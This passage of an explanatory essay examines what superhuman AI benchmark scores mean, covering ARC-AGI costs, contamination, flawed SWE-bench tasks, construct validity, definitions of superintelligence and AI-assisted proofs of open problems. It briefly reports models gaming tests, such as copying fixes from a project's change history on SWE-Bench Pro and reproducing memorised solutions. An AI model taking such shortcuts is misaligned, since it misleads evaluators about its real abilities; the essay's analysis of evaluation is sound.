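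On easy problems, much of a long response may be unnecessary. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version designed to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. At equal token prices, Deep Think's response would cost more than 1,400 times as much.

Companies can delay passing on savings, and they can cut prices without having saved anything. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI lowered the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July 2026. Chips didn't become five times as efficient that day, so the cut may have reflected months of accumulated savings, a smaller profit margin or both, and outsiders can't tell which.

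### What o3-preview's score costs now

Costs have fallen especially steeply on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that the model scored 89.0% on the benchmark's semi-private tasks at $0.02 per puzzle. It beat both of o3-preview's runs from nineteen months earlier, at about 1/1,300 of the cost of the smaller run (75.7% at $26.80 per puzzle, by the latest estimate) and 1/228,000 of the cost of the larger one.

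The larger run generated a thousand candidate answers, so any method that avoided doing so would have looked far cheaper. The comparison with the smaller run is therefore more informative, but even there the fall in cost could be anywhere from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, depending on which of ARC Prize's successive cost estimates is used.

Using the estimate of $26.80 per puzzle for o3-preview, most of the drop in cost to $0.02 came from cheaper tokens. ARC Prize assumed a price of $80 per million tokens for o3-preview, about 290 times DeepSeek V4 Flash's price of $0.28 per million output tokens. At these prices, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and DeepSeek V4 Flash used at most about 70,000 output tokens, so the number of tokens fell roughly fivefold.

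Better chips contributed little to the 1,300-fold fall in cost. If their performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, it nearly doubled over the nineteen months, which accounts for about 9% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from more efficient models and software, shorter responses and the difference between the two companies' prices. Some may also have come from training on similar puzzles, which could make these puzzles cheaper to solve without making reasoning in general cheaper.

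The cost of solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles fell similarly over a shorter period. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2025, a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04 per puzzle, about 1/775 of the cost of the Poetiq result.

These prices reverse the comparison with people at equal cost. Paying a person to solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle would cost $5, which now buys about 250 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model scores well above the average crowd worker but still below the two early testers, and nobody has shown that 250 runs would be enough to match them.

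At the top of ARC-AGI-1, cheaper tokens no longer raise scores. In ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026, ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the low-priced Gemini 3.8 Flash, are tied at 98.5%. They now differ on this benchmark only in what they cost to run.

### Small solvers on one chip

Researchers have also built neural networks that solve only ARC puzzles, with thousands or millions of parameters instead of the billions in a language model. The table shows four of them. Their ARC-AGI-1 scores are from the public evaluation set, so they are only roughly comparable with o3-preview's scores on hidden tasks.

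| Solver | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle, training included |
| mvakde's model | not stated | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours for everything, training included |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76% | 17% | just over 4 hours for everything, training included |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | not reported | 0.85 seconds per puzzle, training excluded |

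CompressARC starts each puzzle with an untrained network. It adjusts the network until it has a short description of the puzzle's examples, then uses that description to fill in the missing grid. It needs no training data beyond the puzzle itself and runs on an ordinary gaming GPU. Chollet and colleagues also describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps a draft answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with a reported 7 million parameters. The developer mvakde objects in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that this count omits more than 100 million trained parameters in the model's lookup tables.

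mvakde got nearly the same ARC-AGI-1 score from a small version of the standard language-model design, without the repeated improvement steps. Training it and answering every puzzle cost 67 cents in total. Much of the score depended on information built in by the developer. When mvakde removed the part that tells the network where each cell is in the grid, the score fell to 24%. Training on one puzzle at a time instead of on all of them together lowered it to 20%, so the low cost per puzzle depends on having a large set to solve at once.

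The best result in the table is from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The network also receives the row and column of each cell. Cognizant trained it on recoloured, rotated and enlarged copies of ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. Training it to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised the score from 70% to 76%. The system then solves several transformed versions of each puzzle and ranks the answers.

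At $3 an hour, four hours on an H100 cost about $12, or 3 cents for each of the 400 puzzles. o3-preview's smaller run cost about 900 times as much per puzzle for a similar score, not counting its training. The crowd workers described earlier solved 60.2% of the same puzzles within two attempts. Cognizant's system, trained from scratch in those four hours, also gets two attempts and scored higher, so it is superhuman on ARC-AGI-1 by that baseline.

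BDH-CQ scores lower, but it reads the examples from the evaluation puzzles when it answers instead of training on them. It stores what it has learned in a temporary memory and works on the solution without writing out any reasoning. It takes 0.85 seconds per puzzle, which costs $0.0007 at a chip rent of $3 an hour. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that this is about an eleventh of the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, even after OpenAI's price cut. Luna scored a little higher, at 34.2%. They compare the rent for their own chip with OpenAI's retail price, so part of the difference is probably OpenAI's overheads and profit.

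Engdahl and colleagues also tested how far BDH-CQ could extend what it had learned from examples. One task was to sort coloured bars by height, after seeing examples with up to four bars. BDH-CQ was nearly perfect with five bars, but produced the correct grid in only 8 of 24 cases with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding an example with eight bars raised the eight-bar result to 13 of 24 on the same inputs.

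None of these solvers could take the other tests discussed here. Cognizant's network has a vocabulary of 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for the layout of the grids, so it cannot take an AIME problem as input. Cognizant acknowledges that specialised models like this cannot replace large language models on every task. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about as much per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and can also write software and answer questions in ordinary language.

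## Whether a high score shows the ability the test is named after

Cognizant's small network can only fill in coloured grids, but a person with the same ARC-AGI-1 score could almost certainly also explain the puzzles. The test is informative about people because their scores correlate with other abilities, and researchers have to show separately that this is true of models.

Psychologists define construct validity as the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark's construct validity is low. Validity also depends on who takes the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would score zero because it can't read, although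 dogs clearly have some intelligence. Conversely, a model can score high but have few of the abilities that accompany a high score in people.

### The bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The percentile was doubtful because the comparison group had taken the exam in February, as Eric Martínez pointed out in a critique summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025). Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below the usual population of test takers.

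Even a correct percentile would mean less for a model than for a person. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) notes that people take the exam closed-book, while a model trained on a large body of legal text in effect takes it open-book. A human candidate also has abilities the exam doesn't test, such as remembering what a client said last week. *Caveat Lector* (2024) concludes that passing is weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems.

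Suppose exam scores and skill at advising clients correlate at 0.5 among lawyers. A lawyer at the 90th percentile on the exam is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The best estimate of their skill at advising clients is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 74th percentile. The same calculation for a model would need the correlation among models, which could be much higher or lower.

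GPT-4 also took an Advanced Placement exam in English language and composition, which American students take in high school, and scored 2 out of 5, between the 14th and 44th percentiles. Few people who excel at the bar exam would do so badly on a high school essay exam. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its results show why nobody should assume that correlations between people's test scores hold for a new model. Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, warns more generally that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

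### Memorised answers, familiar formats and shortcuts

Contamination means that a benchmark's problems, or close relatives of them, were in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the problems and can solve a share a of the others, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

A model that can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised a quarter of the test's answers scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%.

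A company can also train a model on thousands of problems in the same format as the test without including any of the real ones. Students do much the same with past papers, and may learn something useful from it. But the model's score then becomes a poor guide to how well it solves problems in other formats.

A shortcut lets a model find the right answer without doing the intended reasoning. Mitchell describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs and treated a ruler in the picture as an important clue, because photographs of malignant tumours more often included one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models took a shortcut on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro by copying solutions from a project's change history. For the similar test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting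 all history after the date of each bug report before the model starts work, to prevent such copying.

### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong for 10% of a benchmark's problems, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 95% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least half of those problems. It may have seen the key, learned the same mistakes from other sources or guessed what the graders wanted.

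These errors matter most when comparing high scores. Suppose people score 88% on this benchmark and a model scores 94%. At least four points of the model's score come from matching mistakes in the answer key. If people earned all their points on sound problems, the model's lead on those problems is at most two points instead of six.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those that seemed unfair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting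 scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models were still failing. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, and its tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

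The 59.4% figure applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The audit also could find few overly lenient tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the flawed tasks, worth 6.2 points in total, although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. One task's tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1, so information about the project's later history helped it pass.

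A score of 80.9%, or about 405 tasks, can therefore reflect different results on the 418 tasks without flaws. A model that passed none of the 82 flawed tasks would have solved 405 of the 418, or 97%, while a model that passed 31 flawed tasks would have solved 374, or 89%. The second model would have failed more than three times as many of the tasks without flaws, despite having the same score.

OpenAI also tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown. Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse, because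 a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated details that the tests require.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In one example reported by The Decoder, the description asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two. Some of the broken tasks have overly lenient tests, which can raise scores. Without these, AI reviewers still counted about 23% of tasks as broken and human engineers about 25%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the tasks in each group's count.

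These flaws make small differences between top scores much less reliable than large differences lower down. If one model solves 30% of SWE-bench Verified and another solves 75%, the 82 flawed tasks cannot account for the gap. But a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 30 tasks, fewer than the number of flawed tasks.

### Overfitting on hidden puzzles

ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, which should stop models from memorising the answers. But in their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues concluded that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning they had become better at these benchmarks than at new problems in general. The private puzzles resemble the public ones, so a reasoning model that knows the public puzzles well can apply what it has learned to the private ones. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether companies had caused the overfitting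 deliberately.

The evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's software presents each grid as rows of numbers and doesn't mention colours or the name of the benchmark. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

This strongly suggests that the model recognised the format, but gives little indication of how much that helped. ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles so that developers can use them, and knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believed that familiarity improved scores but said they could not measure the effect.

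### Claude Opus 5 on the Witness puzzles

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose format was already public when Anthropic developed the model. The Decoder compared this score with the model's result on Witness, a private benchmark by the researcher Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game, the player draws a path across a grid and must work out the rules from the paths the game rejects.

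Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles, although the Witness results can't establish what data Anthropic used.

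Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, even though it scored far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, though they were still much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

The results in *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) complicate the comparison. The paper tests the models on 17 private games using ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule. Its main harness describes the board in text with a key to the symbols, and keeps a record of past attempts and of the rules the model has proposed. The paper also tests the models with the raw 64-by-64 grid in place of the text, and with a minimal harness similar to ARC-AGI-3's. The table gives scores for the first five levels of each game.

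| Harness | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harness with text board | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Main harness with raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Minimal harness | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

Opus 5's advantage is small when the harness describes the board in text and large when the model has to read the grid itself, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. If Ning's July test also used a text board, much of the apparent discrepancy between the two benchmarks came from how they present the game. This suggests that Opus 5 gained a skill that also works on private games with different rules, though the skill could have come from targeted training on ARC-like games.

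GPT-6 Astra's results are another reason not to judge a model by one benchmark. It scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but its score of 27.6 on the first five levels of Witness was slightly lower than Opus 5's. Over all twenty levels, it led 11.3 to 9.4 and finished 10 of 85 games, while Opus 5 finished two.

A company that trains a model for one kind of test can also improve it at other tasks. Ning and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 22 puzzle games. Its score on the private games, whose rules were not in the training set, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four other benchmarks of discovery, including one on deciphering invented codes. The gains were modest, and a smaller model did not improve under the same training.

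### High scores on hidden and new tests

Models have also done well on problems whose answers they are unlikely to have memorised. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, well above the average human tester. ARC Prize has sent these puzzles to companies' servers during earlier tests, so some leakage is possible. Leakage can't explain how an OpenAI model disproved the geometry conjecture related to Erdős's problem, because there was no existing disproof to include in its training data.

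Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They considered a benchmark saturated when the scores of the five best models were too close to distinguish and near its apparent ceiling. By this measure, 29 showed high saturation, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

If leaked answers were the main reason for high scores, private benchmarks should have resisted saturation for longer than public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks. Private tests can also share a familiar format with public ones, as ARC's do, and the best models can have similar scores without having mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation is good news when a benchmark is valid, because it can mean that models have mastered the task.

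### The common factor across benchmarks

Scores on many benchmarks rise together, as they would if models had a shared underlying capability. Epoch AI compared how about fifteen benchmarks ranked the models tested on them, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

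A valid test of mathematics should agree with other tests of mathematics more than with tests of coding. In Epoch AI's data, the correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This difference is small, so readers can learn only a little from a benchmark's name about what distinguishes it from the others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this kind of check, which psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks.

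Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were positive and fairly similar for tests as different as graduate science questions, SimpleBench's trick questions and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look somewhat more alike.

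A common factor is good evidence against high scores coming mostly from separate leaks of benchmark answers. Training a model on the answers to one benchmark would raise that score and leave the others unchanged. But the factor does not show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In the "contingent" world, companies improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them.

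Scores in two subjects can be strongly correlated whether or not they depend on a shared ability. Suppose companies improve coding and medical knowledge every year through entirely separate work, and models from 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in coding and 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% in medicine. The rank correlation is 1 because both scores rise every year. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises its correlations in this way.

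Epoch AI also found a second, weaker component in benchmark scores. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and very difficult mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. This suggests that companies' priorities affect which abilities improve, but the component was only borderline significant.

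The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. A model could therefore score highly on every existing benchmark without having general intelligence in that sense.

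The factor may also reflect something that benchmarks share but other work does not. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch AI's combined index measures a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which may give a distorted picture of capability. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not answer this objection. A factor calculated from differences between models also cannot show that a model that matches a lawyer's exam score has a lawyer's other abilities.

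### Checks that separate the explanations

Evaluators can test these explanations by changing one feature of a benchmark at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that scored highly on the original test.

| Reason for the high score | New problems in the same format | Altered versions of the same problems | A new kind of task needing the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
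| Memorised answers | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Practice with the format | Score holds | Score mostly holds | Score falls |
| A shortcut in the problems | Score holds if the clue remains | Score falls if the clue is gone | Score falls |
| The ability itself | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |

New problems are most useful when written after a model's training has ended. Epoch AI has also looked for obscure games that models are unlikely to know from training, and chose the text of the card game Earthborne Rangers. A hidden test set stops models from memorising the answers, but developers can still prepare for a known format. Developers don't know which game the 100 positions in Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* come from.

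Altered problems can show that a model relies on familiar patterns. *HardcoreLogic*, cited by Ning and colleagues, changed well-known types of logic puzzle into unusual variants and found that models did much worse. Evaluators need to check that the variants aren't simply harder. If a model falls from 90% to 70% and people fall from 85% to 66%, extra difficulty explains most of the model's drop. If people stay at 85%, the model was probably relying on something that the alteration removed.

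None of these checks fixes a faulty answer key. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could leave out the 82 flawed tasks.

Evaluators can also check whether a model's score matches what its other results predict. Epoch AI's combined index gives an expected score on each benchmark for a model of a given overall level. Suppose a model's other results predict a score of 60% on both an old public programming test and a new private one. If it scores 80% on the old test and 61% on the new one, exposure to the old test is a likely explanation. If it scores 80% on both, the model is probably better at programming than its other results suggested.

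Burden argues that the purpose of evaluating a system is prediction. To test whether bar exam scores predict the quality of models' legal work, researchers could give several models real case files and have lawyers mark the work without knowing which model produced it. If the models with higher exam scores also received higher marks, the exam would be informative about their legal work, even though their training is so different from how people prepare for it.

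## How superhuman scores differ from general superintelligence

Even if bar exam scores predicted the quality of models' legal work, they would be evidence about only one profession. General superintelligence means surpassing humans at practically all intellectual work, so a model can be superhuman on many benchmarks and still be far from it.

### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, in what he called an "intelligence explosion".

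In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a slightly weaker standard, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. If one brilliant poet could still write better poetry than a machine, the machine would fail Good's definition but could meet Bostrom's.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to express general intelligence as a single number. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

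Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, which gives the agent observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards total at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
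- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score 0.188, almost 200 times as much. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score for the same reason. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a strong player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue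 would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. If a different language shortened one description by ten bits, that environment's weight would rise about a thousandfold. The formula doesn't include the cost of computation, so an agent that spends a million dollars on each move can score as high as one that spends a cent.

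François Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has seen. If two models reach 90% on a new kind of puzzle, one after ten practice puzzles and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. With enough training data, a developer can produce almost any level of skill, so a superhuman score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how the model was trained. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests based on this idea may instead measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

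Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed classifying AI systems by performance and generality. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises their scheme, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems at each level can be narrow or general. The Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. A general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and one that is also Superhuman is a superintelligence.

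A model that is superhuman at mathematics, good at programming and mediocre at planning does not fit anywhere in the grid. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general" and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their version better suits the models of 2026, which are far too versatile to count as narrow.

### From some tasks to practically all

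A superintelligent system would have to do practically every cognitive task much better than the people who are best at it, whereas a superhuman benchmark score covers only the tasks in that benchmark. No set of benchmarks can prove superintelligence, because any set leaves out most of what people do.

Weaknesses also matter more when a job combines several tasks. Suppose a model is superhuman at 90% of tasks and each job consists of ten tasks, drawn independently. The model is superhuman at all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of jobs. In the rest, someone has to cover for its weaknesses or the work suffers.

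AI companies talk more often about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about superintelligence. AGI is a lower standard, requiring roughly human ability across many tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which makes the claim hard to test. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI more firmly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows. Those scores do not show that it outperforms people at most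 paid work. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. A November article in the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Whether or not that is right, a system could fall under the bill without meeting Good's or Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

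### Which kind of superintelligence computation can buy

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

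Faster chips make models faster. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 60 words a second, while a person speaks two or three. But a speed superintelligence has to do everything a human mind can do, only faster, and faster chips speed up only the tasks a model can already do. Much work also has to wait for something other than thought, such as a laboratory experiment or another person's reply.

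Cheaper chips and larger budgets let a company run thousands of copies of one model at once, which it cannot do with a human mathematician. But to count as a collective superintelligence, those copies would have to far outperform any existing system "across many very general domains", according to *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo. The studies of agent teams described earlier suggest that a thousand copies working together may do no better than a vote on their answers unless they can divide the task or check their work.

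It is less clear whether extra computation can provide quality. One could argue that a quality superintelligence is only a very fast human, since a person with unlimited time and paper could in principle carry out any computer program by hand. This argument fails because of the words "in practice", since no person could finish the work. A million-token response from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which would take a person more than six billion years at one operation per second.

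Computation can also imitate quality where answers are easy to check. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the key idea for a proof on each attempt, three million independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding the idea at least once, and a proof checker can confirm any valid proof that results. To an outsider, the system would look like a brilliant mathematician, although a single attempt would almost always fail.

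### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is a much harder test than a benchmark because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed, including experts with no time limit. There is also no answer key for a model to memorise, and in mathematics a computer can check the result.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000.

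OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. One problem on the list was an easier version for fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. Its researchers also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

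The winning group had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Multiplying these figures gives 880,000 hours, or about a century of agent time. The true total is lower because many agents joined partway through. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on a formal version of the proof that a computer could check.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens, the total would cost $6.5 million. Willison calculated $15 million for the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems. The cost of running the unreleased model is unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars".

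Besides providing the computing budget, people chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one and arranged the exchange of ideas. OpenAI had begun the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later connected the rumour to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

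On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers and confirmed that the code stated the right theorem.

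Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude towards a promising combination of two ideas, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing*, 2026).

Mathematicians are still working out whether the AI systems had new kinds of ideas or combined known ones with great persistence. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford on OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. He thought it used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it took a completely different approach. If he is right, the full proof is the best evidence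 so far of superhuman quality in mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though by his own account it still has many problems. If someone can repair it, the hypothesis was within reach of one person, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed.

These results are superhuman in a stronger sense than a score on FrontierMath, whose problems people had to solve to write them. They also aren't isolated successes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October. But all 706 come from one field, in which a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. They also don't give a success rate, because companies publish the problems their models solve and rarely list the ones they don't. OpenAI's other Millennium attempts don't help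 much in estimating that rate, because the company moved agents away from them early.

### The uneven record of late 2026

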